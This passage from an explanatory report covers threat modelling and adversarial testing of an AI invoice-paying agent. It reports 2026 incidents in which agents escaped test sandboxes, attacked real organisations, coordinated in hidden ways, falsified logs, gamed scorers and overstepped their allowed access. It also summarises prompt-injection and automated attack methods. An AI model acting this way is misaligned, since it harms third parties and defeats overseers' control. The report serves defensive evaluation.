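|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | Skilled individuals; capable groups that make only a moderate effort |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | A capable state's routine espionage |
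| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The same state when it wants one target above all others |

Each grade has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, with a list of measures that would probably stop attackers of that grade. The grades describe operations rather than organisations, so a skilled criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks many companies opportunistically and as OC3 when it concentrates on one.

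The grades are based on interviews with specialists, who agreed more about weaker attackers than about stronger ones and were very unsure how feasible AI-specific attacks are. RAND judged that eight routes of attack are probably usable only by attackers at OC4 or OC5. A developer that only wants protection from criminals can ignore those eight. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later applied the same five grades to the theft of research ideas, which an insider can pass on in a short conversation, and identified 44 routes.

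The invoice fraudster fits OC2 best, as a skilled individual making a moderate effort. A dishonest finance clerk would be at OC3 even if he had never programmed, because the grade reflects access as well as knowledge. For the same reason, a grade can't replace the declaration. OC3 includes both the clerk and a criminal syndicate, but the clerk would alter the approved list directly, while the syndicate would have to break in first.

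A system can also meet a security level and still be exposed to an obvious danger. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND regards them as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Anyone told that a vendor "meets SL2" should ask what protects the system from the vendor's own staff.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, and model providers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most powerful models. Providers who sign that chapter must define a security goal that specifies which attackers their security measures are meant to stop. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the provider expects. The goal must also take into account what the provider's models can do now and what it expects them to do later. The code doesn't require any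 particular RAND grade.

This obligation falls on the firm that makes the model and concerns theft and unauthorised access, so it doesn't address false invoices. It does support one of the company's assumptions, that nobody has tampered with the weights. The company can't check this itself, but it can ask the provider which attackers the security goal covers. If the answer leaves out foreign intelligence services, the company has no assurance against tampering by them. It may decide to accept that risk for an agent that can spend $10,000 a day.

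### When a threat model is chosen for convenience

Declaring an adversary in advance prevents people from changing the rules after the test, but they can still choose one that is easy to defend against. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues criticised the field of adversarial example research for this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Most papers on defending image recognition assumed the attacker was bound by the usual limit on changes to each pixel, which is easy to state and measure. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations in which an attacker would have to obey that limit, and found few convincing ones. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign or knock it over, so he has no reason to make tiny changes to its colours.

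The pixel limit is still useful because researchers can compare defences only if they all face the same attacker. But an authoriser may learn little about likely attackers from a precise result against an imaginary one. Vendors of AI agents are similarly tempted to test against a published list of injected instructions, declare that list to be the threat model, and report an excellent score.

It is best to derive the attackers from evidence and to give a reason for each one left out. NIST's draft guide recommends something close to this for developers who want to know how criminals or states might misuse a model. It says they should build each threat profile from real data, case studies or expert opinion. Each profile should describe the attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, where the model would help, and what harm would follow. Developers should also record how they chose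 the profiles and why they think the list covers enough, and plan how to update it.

Existing fraud is the natural starting point for the invoice agent's threat model. Criminals were taking over suppliers' mailboxes and sending false invoices long before companies had AI agents to read them. The declared adversary therefore has access to a supplier's mailbox rather than, say, a way to alter the agent's memory directly.

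RAND warns, however, that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public, so a list based on detected attacks will underrate the most capable attackers. Incident records may also understate the threats to agents, because few companies have used agents to pay bills for long. A company that looks only at past incidents will therefore prepare for the frauds that worked on human clerks.

Incentives can fill part of the gap. A thief could take at most about $200,000 from the company. RAND gives $500,000 as an example of what it might cost to buy or develop a way to break into computers through the Chrome browser. No thief would pay that to rob this company alone, which is a reason to leave such an attack out of the threat model. This reasoning could fail if an attacker already owns the method, since, as RAND points out, using it again costs little. It could also fail if 100 companies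 with the same limits use the same agent, because an attack that works on all of them could be worth up to $20 million.

According to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board, an attacker's motivation can suggest how likely an attack is, how much the prize is worth, or how much skill and money the attacker will commit. But the Board finds it hard to turn motivation into a probability except in extreme cases. The company can reasonably use incentives to decide which attackers belong in the declaration, but it should not use them to claim that an attack has, for example, a 2% chance of happening this year.

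The company can then write down whom it has left out.

| Attacker left out | Reason | What would bring him back |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger with no supplier's mailbox | The mail server keeps his messages from the agent | Any message that gets past the rule |
| A thief with several suppliers' mailboxes | The company knows of no such case among its suppliers | Two suppliers hacked at once, or found to share a mail system |
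| A dishonest member of finance staff | He can approve a false account without deceiving the agent, so the company relies on its usual checks on staff | Giving the agent powers that staff don't have |
| Somebody who has altered the payment or lookup software | The company relies on its vendors' security | A break-in at a vendor |
| Somebody who has tampered with training data or weights | The company relies on the model provider and cannot test for this | A new provider, or a weak answer about its security goal |
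| Another AI agent inside the company | The invoice agent takes no instructions from other agents | Any connection to one |

These reasons are not equally good. An evaluator can check the mail-server rule in an afternoon by sending messages from other addresses. The assumption about several mailboxes is a guess about criminals, and if it is wrong, a thief with five mailboxes would have 1,000 attempts instead of 200. The company excluded tampered weights mainly because it could not test for them. This should be recorded as an untested assumption, since later readers could easily think the company had judged tampering unlikely.

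Some exclusions turn out to be unjustified when someone has to defend them. Tallam leaves out attacks that only exhaust a system's resources, which is reasonable in a paper about agents exceeding their authority. The company can't do the same, because its usefulness requirement applies even under attack, and a fraudster might use his 200 invoices to keep the agent too busy to pay anyone else. To cover that requirement, the company has to add a second goal to the declaration and test for it separately.

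## Naming the failures that need no attacker

The company can also lose money when nobody attacks it. The agent might mistake a credit note for an invoice and pay a supplier who owes the company a refund. It might also pay a bill twice because the bank was slow to confirm the first payment. The adversary declaration covers neither case, so the company needs a second list of failures that the agent must avoid or keep rare even without an attacker. The company has to write this list before the test too.

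| Failure | How it could happen to the invoice agent | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | Staff ask the agent to "clear" a supplier's old invoices, meaning file them away, and it pays them | P2 (wrong payments) |
| Faulty tools or data | The lookup tool returns yesterday's approved list, with an account that staff removed this morning | P1 (unapproved accounts) |
| Actions beyond the authorised scope | The agent finds a clerk's bank password in an old email and uses it to pay a $3,000 invoice | The $2,000 limit |
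| Pursuit of a measured target at the expense of its purpose | The vendor tunes the agent to pay more invoices on time, and it stops referring doubtful ones to staff | P2 |
| Errors that spread between agents | A supplier's AI agent misplaces a decimal point, and the company's agent pays the bill and confirms the figure | P2 |

An agent that acts beyond its scope may have understood its instructions perfectly. In the case of the clerk's password, the supplier is genuine and the bill is due, so the payment breaks none of P1 to P4. But the company used the limits to calculate how much it could lose, and that calculation is now wrong.

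When an AI system pursues a measured target at the expense of the target's purpose, researchers call it "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* repeats an example from government security agencies, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates because they require a restart. The company's own 90% usefulness requirement could lead to the same kind of failure if the vendor tuned the agent to that figure alone.

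Errors spread when one agent treats another's output as already checked. The published tests that Baek and colleagues reviewed offer limited help here, because most involve attacks on a single agent. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, also lists user error and data drift among unintentional failures. In data drift, the inputs gradually stop resembling those the system was built for, as when suppliers change their invoice templates.

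### Finding failures with hazard analysis

People who list failures from memory mostly list ones they have already heard about. Safety engineers search more systematically, and one of their methods, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), suits AI agents well. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it to cover accidents that happen even though every component works as designed. The calendar agent that revealed its user's medical appointment failed this way, and Doshi and colleagues based their analysis of it on STPA.

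The method has four steps. The example here is one unsafe action: the invoice agent pays a bill that the company has already paid.

The analysts first write down the losses they care about and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss if conditions are bad enough. Here the loss is paying money the company did not owe, and the hazard is a payment instruction for a settled bill on its way to the bank. This is still only a hazard, because the supplier may return the money.

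Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Finance staff control the agent through its instructions, the approved list and the stop command. The agent controls the payment software, which sends instructions to the bank. In the other direction, the bank confirms each payment, the software records it, and staff see the record and the bank statement.

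In the third step, the analysts take each command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four standard questions for this, which keep them from stopping at the first danger they think of.

| Question about the command "pay this invoice" | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| What if the agent does not give it? | A valid invoice goes unpaid and the supplier stops deliveries |
| What if the agent gives it when it should not? | The company pays a bill it has already paid |
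| What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The agent pays before it checks the approved list, or after a stop command |
| What if it stops too soon or lasts too long? | Does not apply to a single payment, but would apply to a standing order |

Last, the analysts ask why each unsafe case would occur. Much of this step concerns the information a controller relies on. The agent usually pays a bill twice because, according to the information it has, the bill is still unpaid. That could happen in several ways:

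- The bank's confirmation arrives late, and the agent assumes the payment failed and repeats it.
- The supplier sends a reminder with a new invoice number, and the agent reads it as a new bill.
- A clerk has already paid the bill by hand, but the agent's record shows only its own payments.
- The agent suspects a duplicate but pays anyway, because its vendor tuned it to pay more invoices on time.
- The agent sends one instruction, and the payment software sends it to the bank twice after a network fault.

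In the last case the agent makes no mistake, so testing the model alone would not reveal the problem. Each cause suggests a test of the whole system. The evaluator can delay a confirmation, resend an old invoice under a new number, or pay a bill by hand, then see what the agent does.

Late confirmations alone could easily break P2, which allows fewer than 1 wrong payment in 500. If confirmations are late for 1 payment in 100 and the agent repeats every one of those payments, the duplicates alone come to about five times the limit. Such errors also occur in clusters. Suppose the agent pays 20 bills worth $5,000 on a day when no confirmations arrive. It could pay all 20 again, and the daily limit of $10,000 would not stop it. Testing during an ordinary week would not reveal this problem.

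STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of these causes is. It also depends on the diagram, and analysts tend to draw the connections that designers intended. Several of the 2026 incidents involved a connection that nobody had drawn.

### What the incidents of 2026 add to the list

In April a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a database entry with an AI-written summary. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that PocketOS's founder blamed both the agent and the hosting company, Railway, whose system he said had also wiped the backups. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*,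 replies that the backups only looked unavailable and that Railway recovered all the data.

By Abdelwahab's account, nobody asked the agent to delete anything. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a reasonable step. It used a stored access token that covered the customer's whole account. Railway's system carried out the command at once, although people who deleted something through the website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway had assumed that anyone with a valid token knew what the command would destroy. The incident involved one agent and one database, but it is the closest of these cases to the invoice agent's situation because it happened in ordinary commercial use.

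Anthropic's models broke into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, six of which led to these break-ins. Four of the six hit the same company, where the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. Both firms assumed it was off, and neither checked thoroughly enough to find out.

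The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of its 122 runs of hacking challenges, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm, according to its technical paper, as quoted on the software developer Willison's blog. AISI had assumed that agents would attack only the challenge they were given. Its security team contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but by then it had been going on for up to three days. P4 has the same gap, since it requires the invoice agent to stop within a minute of a command but doesn't ensure that anybody will know to give one.

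Incidents occurred in about 1 in 23,500 of Anthropic's runs and about 1 in 12 of AISI's. The tasks, models and test environments also differed, so the company can't use either figure to estimate the rate for an agent that pays bills. The incidents are evidence that a kind of failure can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere.

OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much larger. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, with some of its usual safeguards off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped their isolated test environment, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning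 and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

Several assumptions failed at once. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages. A control diagram would probably have shown a line from that service to each agent and no lines between agents. OpenAI had also given the agents tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent with an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up may keep trying worse and worse methods, which is one reason the invoice agent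 must be able to refer a bill to staff.

The agents were also pursuing a measured target, but they misunderstood it. Most already had the answers the test required, but their written reasoning shows they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI describes the main motive as a search for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Reward hacking belongs on the list under either explanation.

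Bad decisions spread through the agents' messages. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. But some agents refused to take part. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be an email from a supplier's agent saying that a payment "has been approved".

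OpenAI's staff had warnings well before the attack. In late May, a team noticed agents leaving messages, and on 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI believes that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A failure declaration should therefore specify who will see a warning and what they must do.

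OpenAI's agents also reached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, lists the portal among the outside systems that agents affected. It doesn't give the number of runs or explain which control failed, but it reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. An organisation that keeps its logs for 90 days, as many do, would have six days left to examine them. Anyone who assumes that a developer will report an incident promptly may therefore lose the evidence.

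Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to the same article. In about half, the action reached an outside party. In one, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days. The executive puts the true number of incidents above 80, but this is a personal tally, and the executive's company sells protection against such incidents.

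### Whether to treat the model as an adversary

In each of these incidents, an AI model did something that the people affected had not authorised. This has led to a dispute over whether a threat model should list the AI model itself as a possible adversary. For the invoice agent, that would mean testing the system as if the agent were trying to break P1 to P4 with all the access it has.

Objectors say nobody has shown such an intention. Anthropic found no evidence that a model in its runs pursued a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behavior. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the conduct of the agents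 at AISI "genie behavior", which suggests a genie who grants a wish without regard to what the wisher meant.

But Anthropic was judging its own product, and one of its cases fits this reading poorly. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In each, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, and it continued the attack. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Of the other two models, Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The other, an unreleased research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

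The objectors also point to the extra work of planning for a hostile model. Such a model could behave well in every test and badly afterwards, particularly as some models can recognise tests, so good test results would be much weaker evidence of safety. The company would need either safeguards that work whatever the model does or a person to confirm each action, which it has already avoided because of the staff time required.

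People who favour the worst-case assumption reply that it removes the need to judge intent. If the payment software blocks payments to any account not on the approved list, it doesn't matter whether the agent requested one out of malice, confusion or obedience to a fraudster. The incidents support their view that intent is hard to establish. After investigating its own runs, AISI still said it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. OpenAI doesn't claim that its models were malicious, yet it advises organisations to assume that models may find new flaws and attack the controls themselves.

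The Hugging Face incident also gives evaluators a practical reason to consider the worst case, because the agents tried to falsify records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Even if OpenAI is right, an evaluator who expected only honest mistakes would have had no reason to protect those logs from the agents.

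But a team that thought only about hostile models could miss simple remedies. In a test it built after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had said clearly which systems were in scope. Clear instructions would do little to stop a hostile model, so these results suggest that much of the behaviour had other causes. They don't show how bad the worst case could be. If the number of attacking agents at Hugging Face had fallen a hundredfold, seven would have remained, and agents there shared what they discovered.

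A declaration that names the model as an adversary still has to state the model's skill, access and time, just as it does for the fraudster, because assuming hostility doesn't establish what the model can do. OpenAI had tested the barriers around its agents, but the agents got past them by finding flaws that nobody knew about.

The two assumptions lead to different evidence for each of the company's properties.

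| Property | If the model only makes mistakes | If the model may be hostile |
|---|---|---|
| P1: no payments to unapproved accounts | Tests with faulty lists and confusing invoices | Proof or tests that software outside the model blocks such payments |
| P2: fewer than 1 wrong payment in 500 | An error rate measured on realistic invoices | An independent check of every payment |
| P3: no disclosure of account data | Tests of the agent's replies to suppliers | An independent check of every email, which could still miss a secret spread over several replies |
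| P4: stops within one minute | Timed stop commands during normal work | Timed tests of a switch that cuts off payments without the agent's cooperation |

The worst-case assumption adds little work for P1 and P4, because ordinary software can enforce both and the company already has a reason to build it to stop the fraudster. For P2 and P3, the assumption would use up much of the time the agent saves. The company can therefore treat the model as hostile for P1 and P4 and as merely fallible for P2 and P3, provided it records that choice as an assumption.

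If the assumption is wrong, a breach of P3 would be harder to undo than a breach of P2. With P1 enforced, a hostile agent could only overpay approved suppliers, who would usually refund the money, but nobody can take back disclosed account data. The company can reduce the risk of disclosure without judging the model's intentions, by checking whether the agent needs to see the account balance.

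## Testing against attackers who adapt

To test P1, which forbids payments to unapproved accounts, the evaluator has to play the fraudster the company has described. She attacks the invoice agent with the same knowledge, time (three weeks) and number of invoices (200) as the fraudster, and changes tactics whenever an attack fails. She makes several decisions before the first attack.

### Pass marks, scenarios and access

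The evaluator starts with the company's pass marks: no payments to unapproved accounts, and 90% of valid invoices paid on time even under attack. She then decides which stage of an attack counts as a breach, since attacks on agents usually succeed in stages. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that browse websites. They recorded separately whether the agent reached the attacker's page, did anything there, and completed the harmful action, such as typing in a password. If a defence raised an alarm, they counted a success only when the harmful action came first. Their attacker knew how each defence worked but could revise each attack for at most ten rounds. The agent still completed the harmful action about 92% of the time on average.

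An attack on the invoice agent has similar stages. The agent may accept a false account number, prepare a payment to it, and then send the money. Only the last stage breaches P1, but the evaluator records all three. If the agent prepares 15 fraudulent payments and a software check stops them all, P1 has held because of the check, and the company learns that the model offers little protection.

The evaluator then writes 50 scenarios. Each has an honest task, a place where the attacker can put text, a harmful action, and a way to tell whether the agent took that action. The scenarios differ in where the malicious text appears (the invoice, an attachment, a reply to the agent's question), in the excuse for using a new account, and in whether the fraud takes one email or several. Published scenarios can save time, but they need checking. Before running its own experiments, CAISI spent several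 days fixing bugs in the AgentDojo tasks and adding attacks they lacked, such as bulk theft of a user's files.

The evaluator needs the same access that the declaration gives the attacker. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who see the probability the model gave to each possible output and those who see only the finished text. The fraudster sees only the text, but he knows the agent's instructions and filters, so the company has to give the evaluator both. If it refuses, the evaluator is testing against a weaker attacker than the declared one, and a pass would not support the company's claim.

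### Practising on some tasks and measuring on others

The evaluator uses 20 of the 50 scenarios for practice and keeps the other 30 for measurement. In the practice scenarios, she may try anything the fraudster could try on his copy of the agent, as many times as she can in three weeks. In the other 30, she acts as he would against the real agent. She sends up to 200 invoices per scenario and sees only the agent's replies and whether any money arrives. She can use the full 200 in each scenario because the fraudster could send all 200 of his invoices using whichever approach looked most promising.

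She separates the two sets because an attack refined on one scenario may work only in that scenario. A success rate measured on the practice scenarios would overstate how often the fraudster could succeed in others.

CAISI used such a split in its hijacking test. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting these attacks. CAISI's staff and red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from the UK's AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks, then measured them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and workplace-chat settings, which they weren't designed for. This suggests that the invoice fraudster could practise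 on a rough copy of the agent and still attack the real one almost as effectively.

The 81% describes a model from 2024, so it is no guide to current ones. Only the size of the jump is still informative.

The centre's name has changed since then. It was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from an AI developer, called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That name would fit the executive order to rename AI "super intelligence" that Dinner's *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026) describes at NASA.

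### Searching with software

According to Nasr and colleagues, most automated attacks share the same loop. A program generates candidate texts, tries them on the target, scores the results, and uses the best candidates to generate the next batch. The methods differ mainly in how they generate new candidates.

Gradient methods use the model's internal parameters to calculate which small changes would bring it closer to the attacker's goal. They worked very well against image recognition, where an attacker can adjust a pixel slightly. Words can't change by small amounts, and Nasr and colleagues still find these methods unreliable for language models. They can also require many queries. One well-known version uses 256,000 (500 steps of 512 each) to tune a suffix of 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

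Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it when its attacks come closer to working. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of attacks and asks a language model to vary the most successful ones. Neither method needs access to the target's parameters, so an attacker who can only send text and read replies, like the fraudster, could use either.

Nasr and colleagues used these methods and human attackers to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, choosing for each defence the attack they thought most likely to beat it. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, RPO, adds a specially tuned instruction to the model's input to prevent jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning beat it in 98% of cases and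 a gradient method in 96%.

Nasr and colleagues tested defences that only add instructions to the model's input, and saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defence and without it. The defences had blocked particular texts but left the underlying weakness in place. So if the invoice agent's vendor responds to a failed test by adding "ignore requests to change bank details" to the agent's instructions, the evaluator has to search for new attacks, because repeating the ones that worked last time would tell her very little.

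Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computing power to find out whether each defence worked at all. Their results are strong evidence against a claim that one of these defences solves the problem, but weaker evidence that a lone fraudster with an ordinary computer could break one, because the fraudster might run out of time first.

### Searching with people

People can think of attacks that nobody has programmed a search to find. In a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while a static attack succeeded in none.

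*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger set of models. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes on a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered office-style tools, programming, and operating a computer through its screen. Contestants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or part of a web page. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Contestants made 8,648 successful attempts.

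The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover 37 of the scenarios, because the organisers excluded four from an opening round. Contestants still broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, which suggests that contestants were not running out of ideas.

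The contestants could see the whole conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the contestants' success rates as an upper limit for attacks that must work in a single turn. The declared fraudster knows the agent's design and can practise on a copy, so he resembles the contestants more than most attackers would.

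They also found that a few skilled contestants appear to have had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a test by one average consultant could miss most of what a good attacker would find. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked against Opus 4.5. Attacks collected from weak models are therefore a poor test of a strong one.

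### Checking successes, measuring usefulness and stopping

Automatic scoring makes mistakes, so someone has to check the attacks scored as successful by hand. Nasr and colleagues checked all of theirs to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring program. For the invoice agent, the evaluator compares each apparent breach with the simulated bank's record rather than relying on the agent's own account, which the attack may also have changed. She also reads a sample of the apparent failures in case the scorer missed a payment.

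While the attacks are running, she measures usefulness by mixing honest invoices with the malicious ones. If she spreads 200 malicious invoices over ten working days, about 200 honest ones arrive in the same period, and the agent has to pay at least 180 of those on time. The Reflection Team's tests show why she needs to measure both usefulness and resistance to attack. In its version of AgentDojo, a fixed attack succeeded 3.1% of the time against Reflection's model Beam and 1.2% of the time against Nemotron 3 Ultra. But with no attack, Beam completed 87.6% of its tasks and Nemotron 60.8%. The Reflection Team points out that Nemotron's attack success rate was low partly because the model failed to act at all.

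The evaluator stops each search at the declared budget. If she gave up after 50 invoices because nothing had worked, she would not know how well the agent resists 200. If she continued to 500 and only then succeeded, she would have to report that success separately, as outside the declared threat model. Within the budget, she records the attempt at which the agent first failed in each scenario, to show how its resistance changes with the attacker's effort.

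Beam's results show how much the number of attempts can matter. The Reflection Team cut the fixed attack's success rate from 3.1% to 0.3% by adding a short warning to the agent's instructions, but says that neither figure covers attackers who adapt. The team also commissioned Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, an automated system that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario, the same number the invoice fraudster has. Individual attempts rarely worked, but in prompt injection and several other areas, Shade's persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios.

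### Automated attackers built by developers

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections and jailbreaks. The model learned through self-play, training against several defending models that were trained at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when its attack worked, and a defender earned one when it resisted and finished its original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods.

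OpenAI built a threat model into the training. For prompt injection, the attacker could change either one tool result, such as a web page or email, or a few unprotected files. It usually saw the user's latest request and could try its attacks on the defender a limited number of times. An attack that broke these rules received no reward. Otherwise, the attacker might have learned to succeed by altering things a real outsider couldn't reach.

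Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from the Gray Swan contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did better when it could try its attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

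They also tested GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. The invoice fraudster also plans to practise on a simulation, and the vending machine test shows that a simulation can be close enough to the real system for the attack to work.

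OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In a repeat of the contest scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had switched off the defences that surround the model in its products. This is a large improvement on earlier models, but OpenAI produced the figure itself and used the same attacker for training and testing, so GPT-5.6 may have become good at resisting GPT-Red in particular. Wallace and colleagues partly address this by testing on material held back from training, including the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and all tasks in which an agent writes software. On that material, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half the time, and 89% of the time at best. An evaluator outside OpenAI could provide more independent evidence by using an attacker that played no part in GPT-5.6's training.

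Old attacks written by people rarely work on the newest models. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the 2025 contest's attacks against GPT-5.6, none succeeded. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. In that report, the contest's attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. A low success rate for old attacks doesn't show that developers have solved prompt injection.

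### A swarm against Gemini 4 Argon

Kurakin and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, tested that conclusion with new attacks. They wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools from two unrelated fields. In one, a user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record somebody's blood pressure. The attacker plants text in the last tool result the agent reads, and the attack succeeds only if the agent's next step uses the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended details.

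The attacker was a group of 16 copies of one AI model, working in eight teams of two. Each copy could test 20 attacks per scenario, for a total of 320 queries. The copies posted notes for their teammates and could see the best attacks any copy had found so far. Each team also started with a strategy from a library that Kurakin and colleagues had built up in earlier runs against an older Gemini model.

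Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 queries when any of three weaker Gemini Flash models played the attacker. In a separate experiment with one of the three, the resistance rate was 99.1%. When the attacker was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon, the target resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and 66% after all 320. The stronger attacker focused on promising ideas sooner and was better at making the planted action look like a necessary part of the user's task.

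When one of the weaker attackers could read Gemini 4 Argon's written reasoning, the model's resistance within 150 queries fell from 100% to 92%. A company that shows its agent's reasoning to outsiders gives attackers useful feedback.

Two features of the study probably make the model look weaker than a finished invoice agent would be. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the separate defences that normally surround Gemini models, and they deliberately used harmless goals, to measure whether a model ignores planted instructions rather than whether it recognises danger. A model that would record a stranger's blood pressure might still refuse to send money to a stranger's bank account. A third feature could make the model look stronger, because they scored only the agent's next step and so did not test fraud that builds up over several emails.

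In a smaller experiment, Kurakin and colleagues left the outside defences on and used an open model, GLM-5.3, as the attacker. It broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries each. In the main test, with those defences off, the strongest attacker broke the same model in 99 of 100. The attacker, tasks and budget also differed, so these results don't show how much the defences contributed.

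### Why the rates cannot be compared

The four studies reported figures of 81%, more than 90%, 0.5% to 8.5%, and 66% to 100%. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models or defences.

| Study | What the percentage counts | Who attacked | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Attacked tasks, held back from practice, in which the attack worked | Expert red teamers | The agent completes the attacker's task |
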